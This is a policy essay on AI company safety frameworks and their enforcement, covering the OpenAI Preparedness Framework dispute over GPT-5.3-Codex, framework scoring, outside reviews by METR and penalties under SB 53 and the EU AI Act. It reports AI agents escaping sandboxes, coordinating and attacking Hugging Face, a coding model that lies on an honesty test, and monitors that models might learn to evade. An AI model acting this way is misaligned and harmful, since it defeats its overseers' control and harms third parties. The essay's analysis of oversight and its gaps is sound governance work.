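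| | Midas Project's reading | OpenAI's reading |
|---|---|---|
| What sets off the duty | High cyber capability and large-scale internal deployment | The same, plus long-range autonomy |
| What "in conjunction with" does | Describes one of the risks | Limits when the safeguards are compulsory |
| If nobody can measure autonomy well | The safeguards are still compulsory | The safeguards are not compulsory until OpenAI judges that the model has it |
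| Result for GPT-5.3-Codex | A breach | No breach |

### Which reading fits the text

OpenAI's reading fits the clause's purpose. A model is less likely to escape its developer's control if it can't act alone for long, so a company might reasonably save its strictest safeguards for models that can. The uncertainty was also there from the start. When the framework came out, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* summarized the clause as requiring misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment, and added "probably".

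The wording still favors the Midas Project. A reader would normally look for the conditions on a safeguard in the safeguards column, and that column has no condition about autonomy. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, which had sponsored SB 53, said the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

The appendix that the clause refers to is even harder to reconcile with OpenAI's reading. In it, OpenAI lists arguments that a company could use to show that its misalignment safeguards are good enough. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", which means showing through tests that the model can't carry out the harm by itself. If the requirement applied only to models that *had* autonomy, no model subject to it could ever use that argument. Cybersecurity is also the only category in which the framework's main table requires misalignment safeguards at the High level, so the argument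 can't have been meant for some other High category.

Another table in the framework is ambiguous. It calls for a misalignment safeguards report whenever a model is High in *any* tracked category, without mentioning whether the model is autonomous. Read literally, this would have required OpenAI to produce a report for every model it had treated as High in biology since mid-2025. But the sentence appears in the row on long-range autonomy, under the heading "Potential response", so OpenAI could say that the sentence describes a plan for autonomous models.

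The two readings differ over the burden of proof. The Midas Project's reading required OpenAI to show that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked long-range autonomy or else apply other safeguards, while OpenAI's reading allowed it to go ahead because it had seen no evidence of autonomy. The system card applies opposite standards to cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI treated the model as High in cybersecurity because it "cannot rule out" that level, but as lacking autonomy because it did "not yet have evidence" of it. OpenAI also conceded that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and had relied on substitutes.

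The evidence in the card is mixed, so whoever bears the burden of proof will probably lose. The security firm Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in its test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks, which supports OpenAI. But US government testers saw it make progress on difficult hacking tasks over tens of hours, and OpenAI itself described results "suggesting improved long-horizon autonomy".

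If the duty did apply, OpenAI would have had trouble showing that it had complied. It had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, but only by reviewing the models' actions afterward. The company acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on the risks of internal deployment. Its best remaining defense might have been that the deployment was not "large-scale", a term the framework doesn't define.

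A hypothetical redraft shows how little it would have taken to avoid the argument:

> OpenAI shall not give more than 100 employees access to a model that it treats as High in cybersecurity until the Safety Advisory Group has approved a report on misalignment safeguards. The report may rely on a lack of long-range autonomy only if the model has failed every test in Annex B. The group shall decide within 30 days of receiving the report.

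This wording puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, replaces "large-scale" with a number and includes a default. It might not have produced the safeguards, since OpenAI could have amended the clause before releasing the model. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, noted that SB 53 lets companies change their plans as needed. But to amend the clause, OpenAI would have had to announce before the release that it was dropping a requirement, instead of explaining the requirement's original meaning on release day.

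### What followed

The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny any investigation. OpenAI had promised to state its meaning more explicitly in future versions of the *Preparedness Framework*. In May, it published the *Frontier Governance Framework* and designated it as its framework under SB 53. The new document has no clause like the disputed one. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and says it won't deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds measures that "sufficiently minimize risk". OpenAI kept using the more specific *Preparedness Framework* alongside the new document, but no longer presents it as the one that fulfills its legal duty.

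By July, OpenAI's agents had escaped their sandboxes and attacked Hugging Face, the risk that OpenAI had described in the disputed row. This doesn't show that OpenAI broke its promise in February, because different models carried out the attack. They also did so during a test, and a rule about "large-scale internal deployment" may not cover tests. The Midas Project's reading would have bound OpenAI more tightly, but it might not have applied to this test.

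In September the Midas Project made a further allegation, this time about the new framework, under which OpenAI sorts models into three risk tiers for dangers such as hacking and loss of control. Forlini found that OpenAI had published no tiers for GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra, and the Midas Project pointed out that the company's other framework has no assessment of loss of control. OpenAI again said it was confident it had complied.

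On the wording alone, this second complaint is weaker than the one in February. OpenAI wrote that it estimates risks using tiers "where appropriate and practicable", and that it publishes "details of these assessments", which need not include the tier. It also described most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory. The omission is still hard to defend on safety grounds after what happened in July. But a critic now has to show that assigning a tier was appropriate and practicable, whereas in February the critic could point to the word "require".

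California has since sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI did not follow its own internal policies and misled the public about its safeguards. The caption cites California's unfair competition law and a public nuisance provision, not SB 53.

### How twelve frameworks scored

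The *Preparedness Framework* is one of the more detailed company policies. In their study for the research group SaferAI, Stelling and colleagues scored it at 33 percent, one percentage point below Anthropic's RSP and nearly twice the median.

The study grouped its 65 criteria into four equally weighted areas and weighted the criteria by importance. It scored each of the twelve frameworks on every criterion, for a total of 780 judgments. A company scored 0 percent on a criterion it never mentioned, 25 percent on one it partially addressed, and 100 percent on one it met to the highest standard. Commitments worded as "we will" scored higher than those worded as "we may consider". One or two researchers made the initial judgments, and two more checked them for consistency. The study also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score a company would get by copying the best provision for each criterion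 from the twelve frameworks.

| Area | Median | Highest company score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Governance (who decides, who oversees, who audits) | 20% | 49% (Anthropic) | 75% |
| Treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 21% | 41% (Anthropic) | 54% |
| Identification (finding and modeling risks) | 16% | 32% (OpenAI) | 47% |
| Analysis and evaluation (how much risk is acceptable, and how to measure it) | 17% | 28% (OpenAI) | 39% |

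When the companies' best provisions are combined, governance scores highest, probably because companies can borrow boards, audits and risk officers from other industries, though most haven't. Only Anthropic documented an executive risk officer in any detail, and seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit. Analysis and evaluation is the weakest area, even with the best provisions combined. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and the companies often used words like "severe" without saying how to measure them. Almost none described a process for discovering new kinds of risk.

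A company that adopted all of its competitors' best provisions would score 54 percent overall, three times the median of 18 percent. At least one company has already written each of these provisions, which helps answer the claim that firmer promises are impractical.

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to easily predict what a company will decide, judge whether its planned response is good enough, or tell whether it has kept its word. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute illustrates all three problems, even though it arose from the framework with the second-highest score. Because the score is an average, a framework can score well overall and still be unclear on the point where a company comes under pressure.

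The scores have other limits. They measure whether a company described a process, so a company that set its danger thresholds far too high could still score well for having thresholds. A company can also write a good commitment and ignore it. xAI committed to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card. Scores also depend on the scope of the assessment. AI Lab Watch, which looks at a wider range of company behavior, gave Meta 5 percent, while SaferAI gave it 21 percent. The study discloses that SaferAI helped write the framework of G42, an Emirati company that came third. Finally, 34 percent is not a failing grade in the usual sense, because the benchmark comes from industries such as aviation that have had decades to develop their practices.

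### The case against detail

In "Rules versus Standards: An Economic Analysis" (1992), the legal scholar Louis Kaplow explained why drafters shouldn't always be as exact as they can, despite the trouble that vague promises cause. He distinguished rules from standards by when somebody works out what the law requires. Lawmakers who write a rule, such as a ban on driving faster than 55 miles per hour, do this work before anyone acts. If they write a standard, such as a ban on driving at an excessive speed, they leave much of it to the court that hears the case.

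Rules therefore cost more to write, because lawmakers have to study the problem and settle on an answer in advance. Standards cost more to apply, because drivers, lawyers and judges have to work out an answer each time. The choice depends largely on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule costs *R* to write and *r* per case to apply, while a standard costs *S* to write and *s* per case. Over *n* cases, the rule is cheaper when

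n > (R − S) / (s − r).

Suppose a rule on safety testing costs $2 million to write and $10,000 per case, while a standard costs $200,000 to write and $100,000 per case. Their total costs are equal at 20 cases, and the rule is cheaper after that. If ten companies each release four major models a year, reaching 20 cases takes six months. If the rule covers something that happens once a year, such as a model reaching a new level of danger, it takes 20 years, and nobody expects an AI rule written today to last that long.

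Kaplow's argument also depends on the cases being alike. If each one raises different problems, lawmakers will put a lot of work into a rule that fits few of them. For frontier AI, this suggests exact rules for what recurs with every release, such as the deadline for publishing test results or who approves deployment, and a standard for dangers nobody has seen. On this view, OpenAI's "sufficiently minimize" is easier to excuse for Critical models than for High ones, which the company now releases regularly.

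Besides being costly, precise rules about AI go out of date quickly. According to the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced simulated networks for its hacking tests in April 2025, rebuilt another test in July, partly to remove trivial tasks, and added more network scenarios in August, November and February. A law passed in early 2025 that named the best hacking test of the day would have required companies to keep running it after it was obsolete. In Kaplow's terms, the cost of writing a rule that lasts only a year has to be justified by that year's cases.

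A precise rule can also lead companies to comply with only its letter. xAI's limit on lying was among the clearest promises in the industry. According to Gallagher, one week after adopting it, xAI released a coding model that lied 71.9 percent of the time on the MASK test. xAI said the limit didn't apply to coding models. A later model, Grok 4.1 Thinking, scored 49 percent, just under the limit. xAI might have trained the model to pass the test, or the limit might have led the company to produce a more honest model, and the score alone can't show which.

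Finally, legal liability can discourage companies from writing detailed promises. SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its own framework but lets it decide how much to promise. Shortly before the law took effect, Anthropic published a separate compliance document that Gallagher describes as much thinner than the RSP, with risk tiers but no binding safeguards attached to them. OpenAI did something similar in May. Both companies may have had other reasons, such as the need to satisfy Californian and European law with one text. But a lawyer at either company would still have advised keeping specific commitments out of the legal document, because each one adds a way for the company to violate it.

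Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, called SB 53's lack of detailed requirements arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define best practices. Gallagher accepts that legislators shouldn't write technical standards but objects to companies writing their own. In their report on carrying out the law, Singer and colleagues treat the level of detail in frameworks as something California still has to decide.

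### Keeping an exact rule current

Drafters can combine a broad duty with detailed guidance. A statute might require a developer to keep the risk of losing control of its models low, while a separate code lists the tests and safeguards that would normally achieve this. Experts could update the code without amending the statute. The broad duty would still apply to a company that followed the code's wording but defeated its purpose. If xAI had been under such a duty, it would have had to explain why a coding agent that often lies was safe, rather than just saying that its limit on lying didn't cover coding models.

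The *Preparedness Framework* is structured roughly this way, with a broad promise in the main text and pages of possible safeguards in an appendix. But OpenAI warns that the list is only illustrative and that the company might not apply any particular item, so a critic can't hold the company to it. Guidance works better when it has legal weight and is written by someone outside the company. Gallagher points to American accounting, where a private board of experts sets the standards for company accounts under the supervision of a federal regulator. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed an AI version, in which the government would set the outcomes and license competing private bodies, none of which exist yet, to work out how companies should achieve them.

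Scheduled revision deals with ageing more directly. OpenAI promises to review the *Preparedness Framework* at least once a year, but promises only to "potentially update" it. A stronger clause would give each technical annex an expiry date and state what applies if nobody has replaced it by then. Letting the annex lapse would give a company that dislikes it a reason to stall, whereas keeping it in force until a new one replaces it would give companies that find it outdated a reason to help write the replacement.

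A safe harbor, which is a provision that treats a company as complying if it takes certain listed steps, can reduce the fear of liability. The company can still comply in another way if it can justify doing so. The EU's code of practice works somewhat like this for the broader duties in the AI Act.

For a model like GPT-5.3-Codex, a safe harbor might list two measures that OpenAI's own appendix suggests for overseeing a possibly misaligned model: a monitor that blocks harmful actions before they happen, and a log that the model can't edit. If OpenAI had both in place for all internal use, it would have complied whether or not anyone could measure the model's autonomy. If it had only after-the-fact monitoring, it would have had to explain why that was enough. But a company could still comply by using the listed measures after they stop working, for instance once models learn to get past the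 monitor. A safe harbor therefore needs its own expiry date, and it shouldn't cover a company that knows the listed measures no longer work.

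## How outsiders can check compliance

OpenAI promises in its *Preparedness Framework* to make staff log in with multi-factor authentication. The promise is precise, but the public can't check whether OpenAI keeps it.

To check the promise, an outsider would need an observable act, a record of that act, access to the record and a standard for judging it. The act is easy to observe here, because each login either uses a second factor or doesn't. OpenAI would also have to keep a tamper-proof log of every login and let somebody independent read it. Drafters often forget the standard. If a software fault let 2,000 of ten million logins through with only a password, OpenAI might call that almost perfect compliance, while a critic might reply that a thief needs only one. The person reading the log can't settle the dispute unless the promise specifies how many failures amount to a breach.

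Some promises are too vague to check, whatever records a company keeps. In 2023, for example, companies promised the White House that they would empower their trust and safety teams, but they didn't name an act that anyone could look for. When a promise is specific enough to check, the obstacle is usually access, and what a checker can establish depends heavily on who decides what the checker sees.

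| Who checks | What they see | Who controls access | What they can't establish |
|---|---|---|---|
| The public | What the company publishes | The company | Whether it has safeguards it doesn't write about |
| An invited reviewer | Internal reports, logs and staff, on agreed terms | The company | Anything outside the agreed scope |
| An employee | Whatever their job shows them | The company, through the job it gives them | Whether they have seen the whole picture |
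| A licensed verifier | Whatever a law or contract entitles it to see | The state, if the law grants a right of access | Anything outside its mandate |

### Scoring companies on what they publish

Anyone can compare a company's promises with its publications. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* did this for the eight commitments of 2023. It covered the 15 original signers and Apple, which joined in July 2024.

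The researchers turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own words. The promise to protect unreleased model weights became three indicators: whether the company has cybersecurity practices for its weights, whether it runs a program to detect insider threats, and whether it limits access to the staff who need it. They searched each company's own documents up to the end of 2024 and ignored leaks and press reports. A company got a point only if its documents showed it had done what the indicator describes.

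Two researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 363 (76 percent), and the whole team settled the rest. That is a lot of disagreement for indicators meant to be decidable, and the study attributes much of it to the vague wording of the promises.

| Group | Mean score |
|---|---|
| All 16 companies | 53% |
| Seven that signed in July 2023 | 69% |
| Eight that signed in September 2023 | 45% |
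| Apple | 13% |
| Six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association | 74% |
| Ten non-members | 41% |

Early signers and Forum members both scored well, but they are largely the same companies. The seven that signed in July 2023 were the Forum's six members and Inflection, and Inflection scored only 37 percent. Signing early therefore probably had little to do with scoring well. More likely, the large developers publish more about their safety work and were also the ones the White House approached first.

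The companies did worst on securing model weights, with an average of 17 percent. Eleven scored zero, and the best three (OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft) each met two of the three indicators. But these figures measure disclosure, so a company that has excellent security and doesn't disclose it scores the same as a company with none. Apart from one commitment on public reporting, the companies never promised to publish what they did. The eleven also include some companies that hardly develop models, as well as Meta, which was giving away the weights of its flagship model.

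A high score can mislead too. The companies averaged 92 percent on marking AI-generated audio and images, largely because those that made no such models got the points automatically. All 16 met the indicator for reporting what their models can do, which they would do anyway to attract customers. Public documents can show that a company took a step, but rarely that it did so because of the promise. The study recommends that companies publish a report six months after making a promise, listing what they did to keep it and which of those steps they would not have taken otherwise.

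### Reviewers whom the company invites

A reviewer inside the company can catch errors that a reader of public documents can't. In May 2026, METR found that Anthropic's February risk report had counted a missing answer to a staff survey as a negative one. METR would probably have rejected the report's conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low if it had only had the report's evidence. It accepted the conclusion because of later evidence, including its own tests of the model.

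Anthropic published its next risk report in August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the 186-page document, notes that the company had raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about the risk as of July, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of the company's safeguards or alignment training. That reason will weaken as models become more capable. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

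The reviewers read an internal version of the report, which contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These examples led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public version would have had too favorable a view of the monitoring and could not have known that it was too favorable.

For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from the internal report, so they could judge whether Anthropic's evidence supported its conclusion but not whether the evidence was accurate. Anthropic could veto or redact the review. It redacted nothing, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions, which is reassuring about this review. But if a company vetoed a review, the public might never learn that it existed.

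Anthropic gave METR much more access for the report's section on automated research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how METR spent August 12 to October 29 studying benchmark scores for unreleased models and internal training metrics, and interviewing researchers. Anthropic could decline any request. In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two.

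METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The public wording made a close judgment look more settled than it was, though it wasn't false.

According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. METR could still publish its conclusions, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted evidence. Without that right, readers couldn't have known whether the report showed little evidence because METR had found little or because Anthropic had removed it.

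Preparing for outside review can also lead a company to find problems before the reviewer does. Anthropic's own search of 141,000 test logs had found three break-ins. In August, while gathering transcripts to share with METR, the company came across a set that this search had missed. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that these contained a fourth break-in, from January. The company then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. It might have found the fourth case eventually, but it had already published its results and went back to the transcripts because of the request to share them.

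Anthropic announced on October 15 that it had begun giving six staff from METR, a third-party evaluator, almost the same access to internal tools as its own risk assessment team, the Japanese journalist 春夏冬 (2026) reported in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*. They also got company hardware and a place to work, and Anthropic cannot veto the publication of their risk analysis. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had pledged such access in September, citing as a precedent the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

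Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because METR has too few staff, lacks independence, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. An accountant with ties that close might have to give up the audit. Still, METR has publicly disagreed with Anthropic several times, which counts against the suspicion that it approves whatever it sees. The objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic could end METR's access after a critical report, which a bank can't do to its supervisor. The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an external review, but Mowshowitz noted that it had not requested one for the August report.

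### The investigation at OpenAI

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI invited two METR staff members and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, to investigate. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), OpenAI limited the investigation to the 18 days from June 26 to July 13. This excluded more than six weeks of warning signs, since by OpenAI's own account the trouble had begun on May 12.

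OpenAI and the investigators agreed on seven questions: which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, how they worked together, and whether the hacking test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last one. The investigators agreed to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach extended, and how well the company had investigated and planned its fixes. They also left out whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern and how training had produced the behavior.

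The investigators could therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI had done what it should. For example, the June 27 monitoring alert falls within the 18 days, but the staff's decision not to stop the evaluation is one of the excluded questions. Nathan Calvin of Encode told Mission Local that the researchers "did a good job" but hardly touched on OpenAI's organizational failures or what the company knew and when.

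The investigators had planned a single two-day visit and at first received about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. When they pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited them back twice and supplied more, bringing the totals to six days and about 1,300 transcripts. To see what was still missing, they drew 100 random messages from the agents' message board and looked for the transcript in which an agent had written each one. From this, METR estimated that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95 percent of the board's activity. Comparing two records this way is a much better check for missing evidence than asking a company whether it has handed everything over.

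The investigators had only OpenAI's word that the transcripts were unredacted and that nothing critical had happened between June 26 and July 6. They couldn't query the main model behind the attack or search OpenAI's infrastructure themselves. They also had far too much text to read, so they delegated much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had powered about 5 percent of the attacking agents. They didn't catch it lying, but they weren't confident they would have.

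METR took no payment, although it used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI. Its need for future invitations put more pressure on it. METR writes that it knew its report might discourage other developers from bringing in researchers after an incident, and that this affected judgment calls during drafting and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. METR deserves credit for admitting this, but even honest reviewers will face the same pressure if they depend on being invited back.

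An official with legal powers can check a company's compliance without its permission, but a request without such powers may not achieve much. According to Mission Local, members of Congress demanded key records from OpenAI "to little avail". SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed, would have required annual outside audits of the leading companies, but SB 53 does not.

### Employees who report from inside

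Employees may know about problems that an outside investigator wouldn't think to ask about. SB 53 bars frontier developers from silencing or punishing certain employees who report a problem to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53, or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment. The company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way without the report.

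These protections apply only to a "covered employee", someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments had narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had sought. For example, engineers at OpenAI rebuilt a shared system after the agents' activity knocked it out on July 4. If one of those engineers had found the message board and reported it, SB 53 might not have protected them, because keeping a system running is a different job from managing catastrophic risk.

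California's general whistleblower law partly closes this gap. It protects any employee who reports a suspected violation of law, and a large developer violates SB 53 if it doesn't follow its own framework. So an engineer outside the safety team has some protection when reporting that the company broke its framework, but less when reporting a danger that involves no violation of law. The second case could easily arise at a company whose framework contains few commitments.

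Contractors may have neither protection, although SB 1047 would have covered those who worked on the relevant risks. Yet contractors can be well placed to notice a failure. For example, while Anthropic's bioweapons filters weren't running on its contractors' traffic, a contractor whose dangerous request went through might have noticed the problem before the company did.

Even a well-protected employee sees only part of what happens and may misunderstand it. An employee's report gives an official a reason to request particular records, but the official also needs the power to get them.

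### Licensed verifiers

California has begun to set up outside verification of AI. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) describes two new laws that Newsom has ordered state agencies to fast-track. SB 813 establishes a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry for auditors who assess whether AI models and systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

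An auditor might find that a developer had followed its framework exactly, while a verification organization found the model dangerous because the framework was weak. Under SB 53 alone, there is a legal standard for compliance but not for safety, because each company decides what its framework requires.

Licensed verifiers are of little use if developers can decline to hire them. In the same announcement, the Governor of California recommends that the state require independent testing and verification throughout training, development and deployment. This suggests that the two laws create a supply of verifiers but don't yet require frontier developers to use them. Illinois's engrossed bill goes further by requiring an outside audit.

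The announcement doesn't specify who would choose and pay a developer's verifier. If the developer did both, as companies usually do with their financial auditors, the verifier would have a reason to be lenient. Credit-rating agencies had the same problem before the 2008 financial crisis, because banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities.

A hypothetical example shows how strong the pull could be. Suppose a verifier has five clients, each paying $3 million a year, and expects to keep them for ten years. Reporting a serious breach may lose it one client, worth $30 million. Hiding the breach may cost it its license and all five clients, worth $150 million, but only if the state finds out. If *p* is the chance that the state finds out, a verifier interested only in money would report the breach when

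150*p* > 30,

which means that *p* has to be above 20 percent. The state would have to repeat more than one in five of the verifier's assessments, and do it well enough to catch what the verifier had hidden. The required rate rises if the other clients also leave a verifier with a reputation for strictness, which is quite likely in an industry with so few large developers.

The state could instead assign verifiers and pay them from a fee on developers, much as New York plans to fund the office that administers its act. A verifier would then lose nothing by annoying a developer. But officials would have to judge which verifiers are competent, and they too might choose one that never causes them trouble.

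Changing who pays verifiers doesn't remove their personal ties to developers. Many of the people who can evaluate a frontier model have worked at a frontier developer or might like to. Barring verifiers' staff from joining a developer for two years afterward would help, but it would also shrink a small pool of experts. Publishing each verifier's record may offer protection with less of a downside. If a firm had approved 40 models without ever finding a problem, and several of them later caused incidents, the state and the public would have good reason to distrust it.

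### Secrecy and security

Developers have good reasons to keep some information private. Anthropic told METR that its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". If faster AI research is dangerous, as Anthropic believes, publishing the methods behind it could do harm. Describing how a company guards its model weights could also help someone steal them. The White House study acknowledges this security risk, but notes that each indicator had been met by at least one company, so the others could probably disclose more without much risk.

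These reasons justify keeping material from competitors and thieves, but not from a verifier bound to secrecy. Anthropic showed METR much of what it withheld from the public. OpenAI had the investigators work on its premises, where they could read full transcripts. METR's private report included more than 100 excerpts of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI allowed thirty of them to appear in public. Each outsider with access is another person whom a spy could bribe or whose account a hacker could steal, but six more people is a small increase for a company with thousands of employees.

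The public still has to trust the verifier. Brinsa reports that METR acknowledged readers of its assessment must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, conceded that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. A company benefits commercially from hiding embarrassing evidence, and it can describe almost anything about its models as useful to a competitor. It therefore shouldn't have the final say on what is confidential in a review of its own conduct.

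Under SB 53, a developer may redact the documents it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted information for five years, so an investigator can later ask for it. A stronger rule would have a state official or a second verifier read the full text when the document is published and overrule redactions that protect only the company's reputation. It could also make redactions expire. A training method that would help a rival today may be common knowledge in 18 months, and a company would gain less from hiding a bad result if it knew the evidence would become public then.

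## What happens to those who break the rule

A verifier can establish that a company broke its promise, but the finding gives the company a reason to keep its next one only if the company loses something because of the breach.

### When a penalty deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the arithmetic of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Suppose a breach would gain a company G, and the company expects a penalty F with probability p. If it cares only about money, it will keep the rule when

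pF > G.

Here p is the probability that an official learns of the breach, decides to sue and then wins. If the chances of these three steps are 50, 40 and 70 percent, p is only 14 percent.

SB 53 caps the civil penalty at $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in every 26 minutes. New York's RAISE Act allows up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU's AI Act caps fines for providers of general-purpose models at 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For the same company, the maximum is $600 million, or about 11 days of revenue.

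Whether these amounts deter a breach depends on what the company would gain from it. Suppose its newest model earns $50 million a month in profit. The table gives the lowest value of p at which each maximum penalty would deter each of three hypothetical breaches.

| Breach | Gain | $1 million (California, or a first violation in New York) | $3 million (later violations in New York) | $600 million (EU) |
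|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skip a required test | $500,000 | 50% | 17% | 0.1% |
| Release the model a month before its safeguards are ready | $50 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 8% |
| Keep selling the model for six months after a rule requires its withdrawal | $300 million | Cannot deter | Cannot deter | 50% |

The state penalties are large enough to make a company publish a document or run a test, but far too small to make it delay a profitable model. The EU's fine could enforce a short delay if companies thought the Commission was fairly likely to impose it. If the rule required a company to withdraw the model for a year, the maximum EU fine would only cancel out the gain from breaking the rule, even if the fine were certain. Downs and colleagues found that treaties also need heavier punishments to enforce deeper commitments.

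California's penalty could add up if a court found many violations, but SB 53 is unclear about how to count them. If each day of an early release counted as a separate violation, the penalty for a month would be up to $30 million, which is still less than the gain. Actual fines may also fall below the maximums, because California's law ties the amount to the severity of the violation, and the Commission has to consider how serious an infringement was and how long it lasted.

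Illinois may raise the chance of detection more than the other two states do, because its outside auditors could find breaches that a state official would never hear about. But if the penalty is much smaller than the gain from breaking the rule, even perfect detection won't deter a company that thinks only of fines.

A court's finding that a developer ignored its own safety rules could also drive away customers and employees, or lower its share price in an initial public offering. If the finding cost the $20 billion company 1 percent of its revenue for a year, it would lose $200 million, which is 200 times SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The lawsuit may therefore matter more than the fine. But that depends on the public hearing about the breach and caring, and a company can often make the breach less clear by disputing what its promise meant.

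### Europe's powers since August

The Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, a year after the providers' duties took effect. Companies that placed a model on the EU market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring it into compliance.

The Commission can now demand documents, evaluate a model itself and require a provider to reduce a serious risk. It can also fine a provider that supplies false information or refuses access to a model. Without these fines, a company might decide it is better off hiding a breach than admitting it.

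The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. If the $20 billion company's main model brings in $4 billion a year in Europe, a six-month withdrawal would cost it $2 billion in revenue, more than three times the maximum fine. Withdrawal would also stop the risky activity in Europe, whereas a company could pay a fine and continue it. But the Commission's powers are only four months old, so companies can only guess how likely it is to use them.

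### How a voluntary promise becomes enforceable

California, New York and Illinois have all turned company safety frameworks into legal documents. California's SB 53 does this most simply, by making large developers liable for a civil penalty if they fail to comply with their own frameworks. The Attorney General doesn't have to prove that the failure hurt or deceived anyone, only what the framework required and that the company didn't comply, though the first is difficult when the company hedged every sentence. The law firm Latham & Watkins notes that whistleblowers who sue over violations of their own rights can recover their legal fees.

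Laws against misleading statements reach beyond the framework and can apply to a blog post, a system card or an executive's speech. California's Unfair Competition Law bans "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business practices, and to prove fraud under it, the state has to show only that a statement was likely to deceive the public. Many states have similar laws. The Florida Attorney General's Office is suing OpenAI over harms to ChatGPT users under a law on deceptive and unfair trade practices, and wants to hold its chief executive, Sam Altman, personally liable. An executive who is personally liable can't treat the judgment as a cost of doing business for the company.

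SB 53 bans false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk but exempts those a company made reasonably and in good faith. A general law can supply a penalty that a more specific law lacks. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish a summary of their training data but has no enforcement provision, and LawAI expects the state to enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law.

The weakness of these laws is that they depend on what a company has said. A company that promises "rigorous monitoring" and doesn't monitor has misled the public, but a company with more dangerous models may have broken no promise if it never mentioned monitoring.

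A company can also bind itself in an agreement with a regulator. OpenAI needed California's consent to restructure in 2025 because a charity controlled its business. *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (California Attorney General's Office, 2025) says a year and a half of investigation and "extensive negotiations" produced concessions on the use of charitable assets, safety and keeping the company in California. *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (Shopifreaks, 2026), which summarizes a Politico report, describes a binding agreement with security commitments, including an internal committee that reviews each model's safety and security. Delaware's attorney general, who reviewed the same restructuring, said the committee could halt a release even if OpenAI's own thresholds allowed it.

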